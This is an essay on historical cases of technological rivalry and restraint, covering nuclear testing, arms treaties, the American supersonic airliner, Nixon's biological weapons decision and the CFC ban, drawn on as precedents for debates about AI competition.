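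The other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. Suppose deterrence has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 2 percent and gets most of the benefit of peace. Over a century, the risk is 39 percent. Each generation can therefore selfishly keep the weapons and leave most of the danger to later ones. The article calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons", because people neglect rare disasters.

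The Collingridge dilemma explains American hesitation better than it explains Stalin's refusal, since agreement in Washington about the danger would not have bound him. The second explanation fits Eberhart's unworried majority well, but it is more about keeping the bomb than building it. Both explanations might apply to AI, which companies and armies already use while experts disagree about the danger.

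### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. Sputnik harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to Chicago. Americans who had assumed their country led in technology now heard that it was behind. A month later, a panel of outside experts known as the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

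Eisenhower doubted this, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. He couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights, and they covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter. The people who saw the evidence were less alarmed than those who didn't, as we would expect if evidence mattered. But they also had different interests, since Democrats wanted to win an election and the air force wanted more missiles.

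Better evidence came from the Corona satellites, which began returning film in August 1960. Earlier intelligence forecasts had allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

The estimate ended the missile gap as a serious argument within the government, but President Kennedy continued the buildup. He had asked Congress for more missiles that March, even though his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters there was no gap. The administration now justified the missiles mainly by the need for a force that could survive a surprise attack, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. This was a reasonable purpose, and the new evidence may have helped McNamara resist air force officers who wanted far more missiles. But the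 false claim of a gap had helped to start the program, which no longer depended on that claim by the time satellites disproved it.

Sputnik also gave opponents of nuclear testing a way to reach the president. Eisenhower responded to the public alarm by appointing a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and bringing a committee of scientists into the White House. Until then, most of his advice on testing had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests. In the spring of 1958, Killian's committee advised that a test ban would favour the United States, because it would stop the Soviet Union from catching up in weapon design. That autumn, the two countries and Britain suspended testing.

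A year after the event that did most to spread the race frame, the United States had stopped nuclear tests, partly because of an argument about staying ahead. Another explanation, from Graham, is that Eisenhower knew most Americans supported a ban that applied to both sides. The two explanations are compatible, since public support could make a ban politically safe while the scientists made it look militarily safe.

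### Fallout and the campaign against testing

Histories of the test ban usually begin with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died.

Scientists then traced fallout into children's bodies. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones. Researchers in St. Louis collected thousands of baby teeth and in 1961 reported rising levels of strontium-90 in them. The chemist Linus Pauling had already sent the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961, women marched against testing in dozens of American cities. The organisers put their number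 at 50,000.

Graham argues that historians have overstated the influence of fallout. The polls he collected, some national and some from single states, show that Americans learned a lot about it without turning against American tests.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Going ahead with American hydrogen bomb tests, April 1954 | 71% in favour |
| Stopping American tests, with no mention of other countries, mid-1950s | 15% in favour, 80% against |
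| Stopping tests if all countries agree to, mid-1950s | About 65% in favour |
| Could describe fallout | 17% in 1955, 56% in 1961 |
| Gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or support a ban, 1958–1963 | About 10–20% |
| Doubted the Soviet Union would keep a test ban agreement, July 1957 | 80% |

Pollsters first asked whether the United States should stop its own nuclear tests, then asked those who said no whether they would support an agreement that included the Soviet Union. The second question raised support from 15 to about 65 percent, even though most of the public distrusted the Soviet Union. An argument for restraint can therefore persuade people who still fear a rival when the limit binds both sides.

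According to Graham, the campaigners mostly missed this. By pressing for an American halt to testing, which few people wanted, they hid the strong support for a joint halt with the Soviet Union. The weakness of a halt without a treaty became clear when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Kennedy announced that the United States would do the same, and 89 percent of people in a Minnesota poll approved.

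Graham's case against fallout as a cause is weaker than his case about public opinion. He himself finds that leaders usually mistake the views of politically active people for those of the whole public. If so, marchers and scientists could have influenced Eisenhower and Kennedy without changing most voters' minds. Fallout also angered people in Japan, India and other countries, whose governments could complain directly to Washington.

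Timing doesn't settle the question either. In 1952, before the public worried about fallout, Vannevar Bush proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, without success. Serious talks began only after the fallout controversy, but by then the United States also had a new science committee and a president who had safely won re-election.

### Cuba and the limits of the 1963 treaty

In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Graham finds little evidence that the crisis changed Americans' views on a test ban, since most already wanted a joint one. As a focusing event, it seems instead to have affected Kennedy and Khrushchev, who exchanged letters about a ban and reached an agreement the following summer.

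Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by giving up such tests. Khrushchev's relations with China were collapsing, which gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. Because all this happened within about a year, we can't say whether the treaty would have followed without the crisis.

The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The main official reason was verification. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

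A gap of four or five inspections looks small enough to bridge. This suggests that Kennedy was also worried about the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited ban only on conditions that included a vigorous program of underground tests. With that assurance, the Senate approved the ban by 80 votes to 19.

Graham adds that Kennedy learned how popular a joint ban was only after he had decided to seek a limited one. This may have made him too cautious, but a favourable poll would not have persuaded Khrushchev to admit more inspectors. The verification dispute and the military's opposition better explain why Kennedy sought a limited ban.

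The fallout campaign may also have made a partial ban easier to accept. Underground tests release much less radioactivity, so moving tests there removed most of the danger to children's teeth but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A safety argument that persuades people by describing one visible harm may lead to a measure that removes only that harm.

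### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's change of tone

In the early 1980s, a movement across the United States demanded that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Its call for a joint freeze avoided the mistake Graham found in the earlier campaign. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters in eight of nine states approved freeze proposals. President Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage.

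The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983. Later that month, it voted to release money for the new MX missile. Many members evidently found it easier to support restraint in general than to give up a particular weapon.

Reagan's own language changed soon afterwards. In March 1983 he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in January 1984 he gave a speech about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. The political scientist Beth Fischer, who calls this the "Reagan reversal", points out that it came more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't have caused it.

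Fischer gives much of the credit to frightening events in the autumn of 1983. In October, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In November, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some aircraft on alert. A week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to reassure them.

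Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not truly expected an attack, but a presidential advisory board criticised that conclusion in a secret 1990 report. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare was largely a myth. Even if Miles is right, Reagan could have changed his mind because he believed Soviet leaders were afraid. But the most detailed intelligence about their fears seems to have reached him only after his January speech.

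Reagan also had less dramatic reasons to change his tone. He had always said he would negotiate once American forces were stronger, and by 1984 Congress had paid for much of his buildup. He faced re-election while a large peace movement opposed him, and he had disliked nuclear weapons for years. The film, the exercise and the start of the election campaign came within about three months of each other, so the dates can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

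### Gorbachev and the 1987 treaty

A friendlier tone did not produce an agreement by itself. The arms control historian Cameron describes how unhappy the strategist Thomas Schelling was with the negotiations in the winter of 1985. Two years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, more than 2,600 in total.

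The clearest change in between was in Moscow, where Gorbachev wanted to reform a weak economy and needed calmer relations with the West. In February 1987, he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned missile defences. Economic need can't be the whole explanation, because earlier Soviet leaders had faced many of the same problems without making such concessions. Gorbachev also listened to scientists who favoured arms control, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had shown him what radiation could do even without a war.

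Supporters of Reagan's policy say that American strength forced Gorbachev to give way. Supporters of the peace movement reply that Western governments would not have been ready for a deal without years of protest. The treaty's origins give both sides some support. Reagan first proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, when huge crowds in Europe were protesting against new American ones. Some of his officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

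The Baruch Plan had also been useful to officials who expected a refusal, and in 1946 they got one. But when Gorbachev accepted Reagan's proposal in 1987, Reagan could hardly reject it himself. An offer that a government makes mainly to look reasonable can therefore become a real commitment if the rival's interests change.

Gorbachev also accepted inspections far more intrusive than those Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on. American inspectors would watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory for up to thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors would do the same at a plant in Utah. Senators could now vote for restraint without having to trust Moscow, and they approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

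## Supersonic airliners, biological weapons and CFCs: when competition did not prevent restraint

The missile treaty of 1987 bound both superpowers. In 1971, by contrast, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner without asking anything of Britain, France or the Soviet Union, which went on building theirs.

### A plane to beat Concorde

Britain and France announced in November 1962 that they would build the supersonic Concorde together. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), already wanted an American supersonic airliner. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) reports that he immediately used the news to warn President Kennedy that the country would lose its lead in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his warning of May 1963 that without its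 own supersonic airliner the United States "will lose prestige in the eyes of the world". On June 4, Pan American ordered six Concordes, and the next day Kennedy committed the government to building a better plane.

Kennedy's advisers knew that the main objection was the sonic boom. A supersonic plane trails a shock wave along its whole route, and people in a strip tens of miles wide hear it as a bang. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot in normal flight and predicted "significant public reaction" at 2.5. Primack and von Hippel describe in *The Supersonic Transport* how the limits were loosened when engineers ran into trouble. By 1969 the planned aircraft weighed more than twice as much as Kennedy had proposed, and its expected boom had risen to 2 pounds per square foot in normal flight and 3.5 during acceleration.

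The economic case for the plane was weak from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market forecasts the proposal used, had found "no economic justification" for it. Horwitch calls the Concorde threat a shield against such criticism. Most of the senior officials who oversaw the American program in the mid-1960s, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, doubted that Concorde would be a serious competitor, so FAA officials kept sending them favourable reports about Concorde's progress. The threat helped keep the program alive, but it never persuaded McNamara to speed it up.

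### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

Between February and July 1964, the FAA had air force jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to find out how much noise people would tolerate. About one in four local jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate the city's selection, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). Residents still made 655 complaints in the first week.

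Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times. In *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, Borsky reports that 91 percent at first thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day, but only 73 percent thought so by the end. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. Borsky attributes most of this increase to the booms becoming louder during the test.

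The survey included an early, rough test of the race frame. About a third of residents said that a supersonic civilian plane was "absolutely necessary" for the country. Interviewers reminded everyone else that the French, British and Russians were already building one, and asked whether Americans would need one too if those countries had it. About 60 percent then said it was absolutely necessary. It is unclear from the report whether this means 60 percent of everyone or of those who heard the second question, so the total could be from 60 to about 73 percent, far above the initial third in either case. But the survey had no control group, and neither did the later poll that measured Americans' views on AI before and after mentioning China.

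Residents who thought the plane was needed also tolerated the noise better. At the end of the test, 92 percent of those who considered both the plane and the local booms necessary said they could accept eight a day, compared with 57 percent of those who considered neither necessary. Part of this gap may exist because people who hated the noise decided that the plane was pointless. Even among the plane's strongest supporters, the share who thought Oklahoma City had to put up with booms fell from about three-quarters to 55 percent. An argument from rivalry that persuaded people in an interview seems to have become less persuasive after they had lived with the booms for several months.

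### Whether noise or money stopped the airliner

If the argument from rivalry depended mainly on the rival's progress, it should have been strongest in 1969, when Concorde first flew in March and broke the sound barrier in October.

President Nixon had by then ordered two reviews of the American plane. Panels of officials reported that the foreign threat was not materialising and that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. Outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government end its support. Nixon continued the programme anyway, saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport".

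Congress at first paid little attention to this evidence either. The officials' report was public by December 1969, when only 22 senators voted to cut off the money, but a year later 52 did. In between, environmental groups had made the plane an election issue, and Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, had told Congress that exhaust from 500 supersonic planes might damage the ozone layer and change the climate. Garwin testified that one of the planes would be as loud at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the subsidy.

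A change in House procedure also helped the plane's opponents. Until 1971, members could vote on many amendments without leaving a record of their names, so a member could support the plane in Washington and criticise it at home. Under new rules, the House recorded names when it voted 217 to 203 against the plane on March 18. The Senate agreed six days later, by 51 votes to 46, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971). When the House tried to revive the program in May, Nixon praised the House for defending American "technological leadership", but the Senate rejected the attempt by 58 votes to 37, according to The Press's *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

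Historians disagree about what decided the result. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that the sonic boom was key to the opposition's victory. For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and received 114 useful answers. Most members who had always supported the plane blamed the environmental movement for its defeat. But those who had switched from support to opposition more often mentioned cost, and Bell concluded that neither objection would have been enough alone.

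His evidence about the switchers is limited, because only about 20 of them gave useful answers, three years after the vote. Politicians might also prefer to be remembered for saving money rather than for giving in to protesters. Still, several said they liked the plane but didn't want taxpayers to pay for it. They could vote no because of the cost without conceding anything about the environment.

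Noise did a lot to stop the plane, partly by making it a bad investment. Senator Hugh Scott told Bell that concessions to environmental complaints had made the plane's economics worse. The most important concession was probably the administration's promise that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, which removed much of its market.

Supporters of an American supersonic airliner had warned that without one, American airlines would have to buy Concordes. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in 1973, and no American airline ever bought one.

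### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, two months after he decided to continue the supersonic airliner program, Nixon gave up the country's biological weapons. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe these weapons as a less familiar part of the arms race with the Soviet Union, in which both countries had advanced capabilities by the late 1960s. The argument for keeping them was that an enemy who used biological weapons should expect retaliation in kind. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had finally succeeded after 25 years of work.

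In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died or fell ill near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a plane sprayed nerve agent in a test. The deaths led to hearings and hostile news coverage, and accounts of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons often begin with them. They seem to have drawn attention to both chemical and biological weapons, which officials then judged separately. Nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept the chemical stockpile, promising only that the United States would not use lethal chemicals first. If the sheep deaths had decided the matter, we would expect him to have given up nerve agents before biological weapons.

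Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of biological weapons in the spring of 1969, and Nixon later described it as the first thorough review at presidential level. It moved evaluation of the program from the Army Chemical Corps, which ran it, to the National Security Council, where officials could compare germ weapons with the rest of the country's arsenal. Germ weapons compared poorly because they take days to work, the wind can carry them to the wrong people, and American nuclear weapons already gave an enemy good reason not to use germ weapons.

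Scientists reached the White House through a personal connection. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and had helped collect more than 5,000 scientists' signatures against biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He argued that these weapons gave weaker countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed them. This made competition a reason for restraint, since a country that already leads in expensive weapons has little to gain from a contest in cheap ones.

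The foundation writes that the council "overwhelmingly agreed" that the weapons were unnecessary, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some offensive capability. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. All of these probably mattered, but the weapons' low military value best explains why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept nerve agents. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years while continuing defensive research.

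### What the Soviet Union did next

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some former Soviet scientists have said that they never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

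The American review had examined whether the United States needed biological weapons, and its conclusion that it didn't was not binding on the Soviet Union. That conclusion also made verification seem less important. The invented senator insisted on knowing whether a rival would comply because she thought a 60-day delay would seriously harm her country. Nixon's advisers thought that giving up biological weapons would barely weaken the United States, so they could accept a treaty that nobody could verify. This was a reasonable judgement about American military strength, but the danger of an accident or an attack remained. A government that gives up a weapon because it doesn't need it may have little reason to bargain hard to make others give it up too.

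### CFCs: from one country's rule to everyone's

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The ban was fairly cheap because manufacturers could use other gases or simple pumps, and many customers had already stopped buying the sprays.

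The ban also gave American producers a competitive argument against further limits. Canada and a few other countries passed similar bans, but the governments of the main European producers did not. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, American companies replied that they would lose business to foreigners while the ozone layer gained little. The proposal stalled. The companies had a point, because a CFC molecule does the same damage wherever it is released.

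In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. The discovery alarmed the public, although scientists had not yet shown that CFCs were the cause. In September 1986, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed an international limit.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, influenced by the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule would create a market for more expensive substitutes that only it and a few other companies could make.

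An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of American regulation could change an American producer's position. Suppose its business is worth 10 with no new rules, 6 if a limit applies everywhere and 2 if a limit applies only in the United States. If the company blocks a treaty, there is a probability q that Congress will regulate American companies alone. Blocking the treaty is worth 10 − 8q on average, which is less than 6 once q is above one-half. If substitutes raise the value of the worldwide limit to 8, the company should prefer a treaty once q is above one-quarter.

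By 1986 the chance of an American limit on CFCs was no longer small. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency to force it to act, and senators were preparing bills to cut American production whatever other countries did. American producers had opposed further rules for fear that foreign competitors would not face them. As an American rule became more likely, the same fear led them to want an international one. This may also explain why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s, a question raised in a case study by INSEAD (2026). An American limit was unlikely then, and the company had no profitable substitute to sell.

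The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could not expect to win its competitors' customers by refusing to join. Negotiators of the biological weapons treaty had nothing comparable to offer or threaten.

DuPont still resisted going further. In early March 1988, it wrote to senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile report by Greenpeace. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

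DuPont later told Congress that it had made this decision because of the science. The timing supports that explanation, since the company's commercial interests can't have changed much in three weeks. Commercial interests seem to better explain its position in 1986, because the cause of the ozone hole was still unproven. DuPont may have first accepted a common rule out of commercial interest, then accepted a much stricter one because of the evidence.

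### The three cases compared

| | Supersonic airliner | Biological weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | No single one; months of booms over Oklahoma City and a growing environmental movement | The sheep deaths of 1968, although a chemical weapon caused them | The ozone hole, reported in 1985 |
| New evidence | Louder booms and higher costs than Kennedy had planned; possible damage to ozone | A review that found little military use | Measured ozone loss, with proof of the cause only after the treaty |
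| New venue | From the White House to Congress, with recorded votes | From the Army Chemical Corps to the National Security Council | From American regulators to treaty talks |
| Changed interests | Members of Congress faced voters; the plane lost its routes over land | A nuclear power had little to gain from cheap weapons | Producers feared an American rule and had substitutes to sell |
| What rivals did | Continued | Signed a treaty and cheated | Accepted the same rule |

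In all three cases the decision moved to a new venue, but American leaders also came to think they had less to lose from restraint. By the time they acted, many of them thought that the airliner would lose money, that germs were poor weapons or that companies could replace CFCs. None of them had to give up something they still considered essential to national power. These cases are therefore weak evidence that safety arguments can prevail over arguments from rivalry when a technology seems enormously valuable.

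The three cases are also a biased sample, because restraint won in all of them. Suppose a historian lists 100 technological contests, and restraint won in only 10. She finds that the venue changed in 9 of those 10 and concludes that a new venue matters. But if the venue also changed in 81 of the other 90, the change made no difference, because restraint won 10% of the time with or without it. She could discover this only by studying the contests in which restraint lost.

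Restraint is easier to remember when it is marked by an event, such as a Senate vote or the signing of a treaty. A program that continues despite objections usually has no such event. Some restraint is also hard to find, because governments may quietly drop an idea before anybody campaigns against it. People who argue about AI add another bias by choosing the precedent that suits them. Supporters of a limit cite the Montreal Protocol, while opponents cite the Soviet biological weapons program.

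### Concorde, which went ahead

Comparing similar projects that ended differently is more informative, and the supersonic contest allows such a comparison. Concorde's developers also faced rising costs and complaints about noise. Horwitch describes how Stephen Enke, an economist working for McNamara, flew to Paris and London in January 1966 to explore "time phasing", a proportional slowdown of both sides' programs. Enke found the British gloomy about their expected losses but afraid that France would keep them out of the Common Market if they withdrew. Somebody leaked the talks to the British press, the FAA responded with more good news about Concorde, and the talks slowed neither program.

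Mary Goldring, an editor at *The Economist*, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde project years earlier if it had considered only the costs. Bell reports that she thought Britain had stayed because of its treaty with France, the loss of face and 60,000 jobs. With heavy subsidies, Britain and France built 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union built 17 Tu-144s, according to *The Other SSTs* in *Invention & Technology*.

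The evidence about noise and cost was at least as bad for Concorde as for the American plane, so it can't explain why only one of them survived. The institutions differed more. Congress had to approve new money for the American program, which gave opponents repeated chances to stop it, whereas Britain had promised France by treaty to help finish Concorde. Rivalry with the United States helped start Concorde, but Britain and France kept paying for it after the American program ended in 1971.
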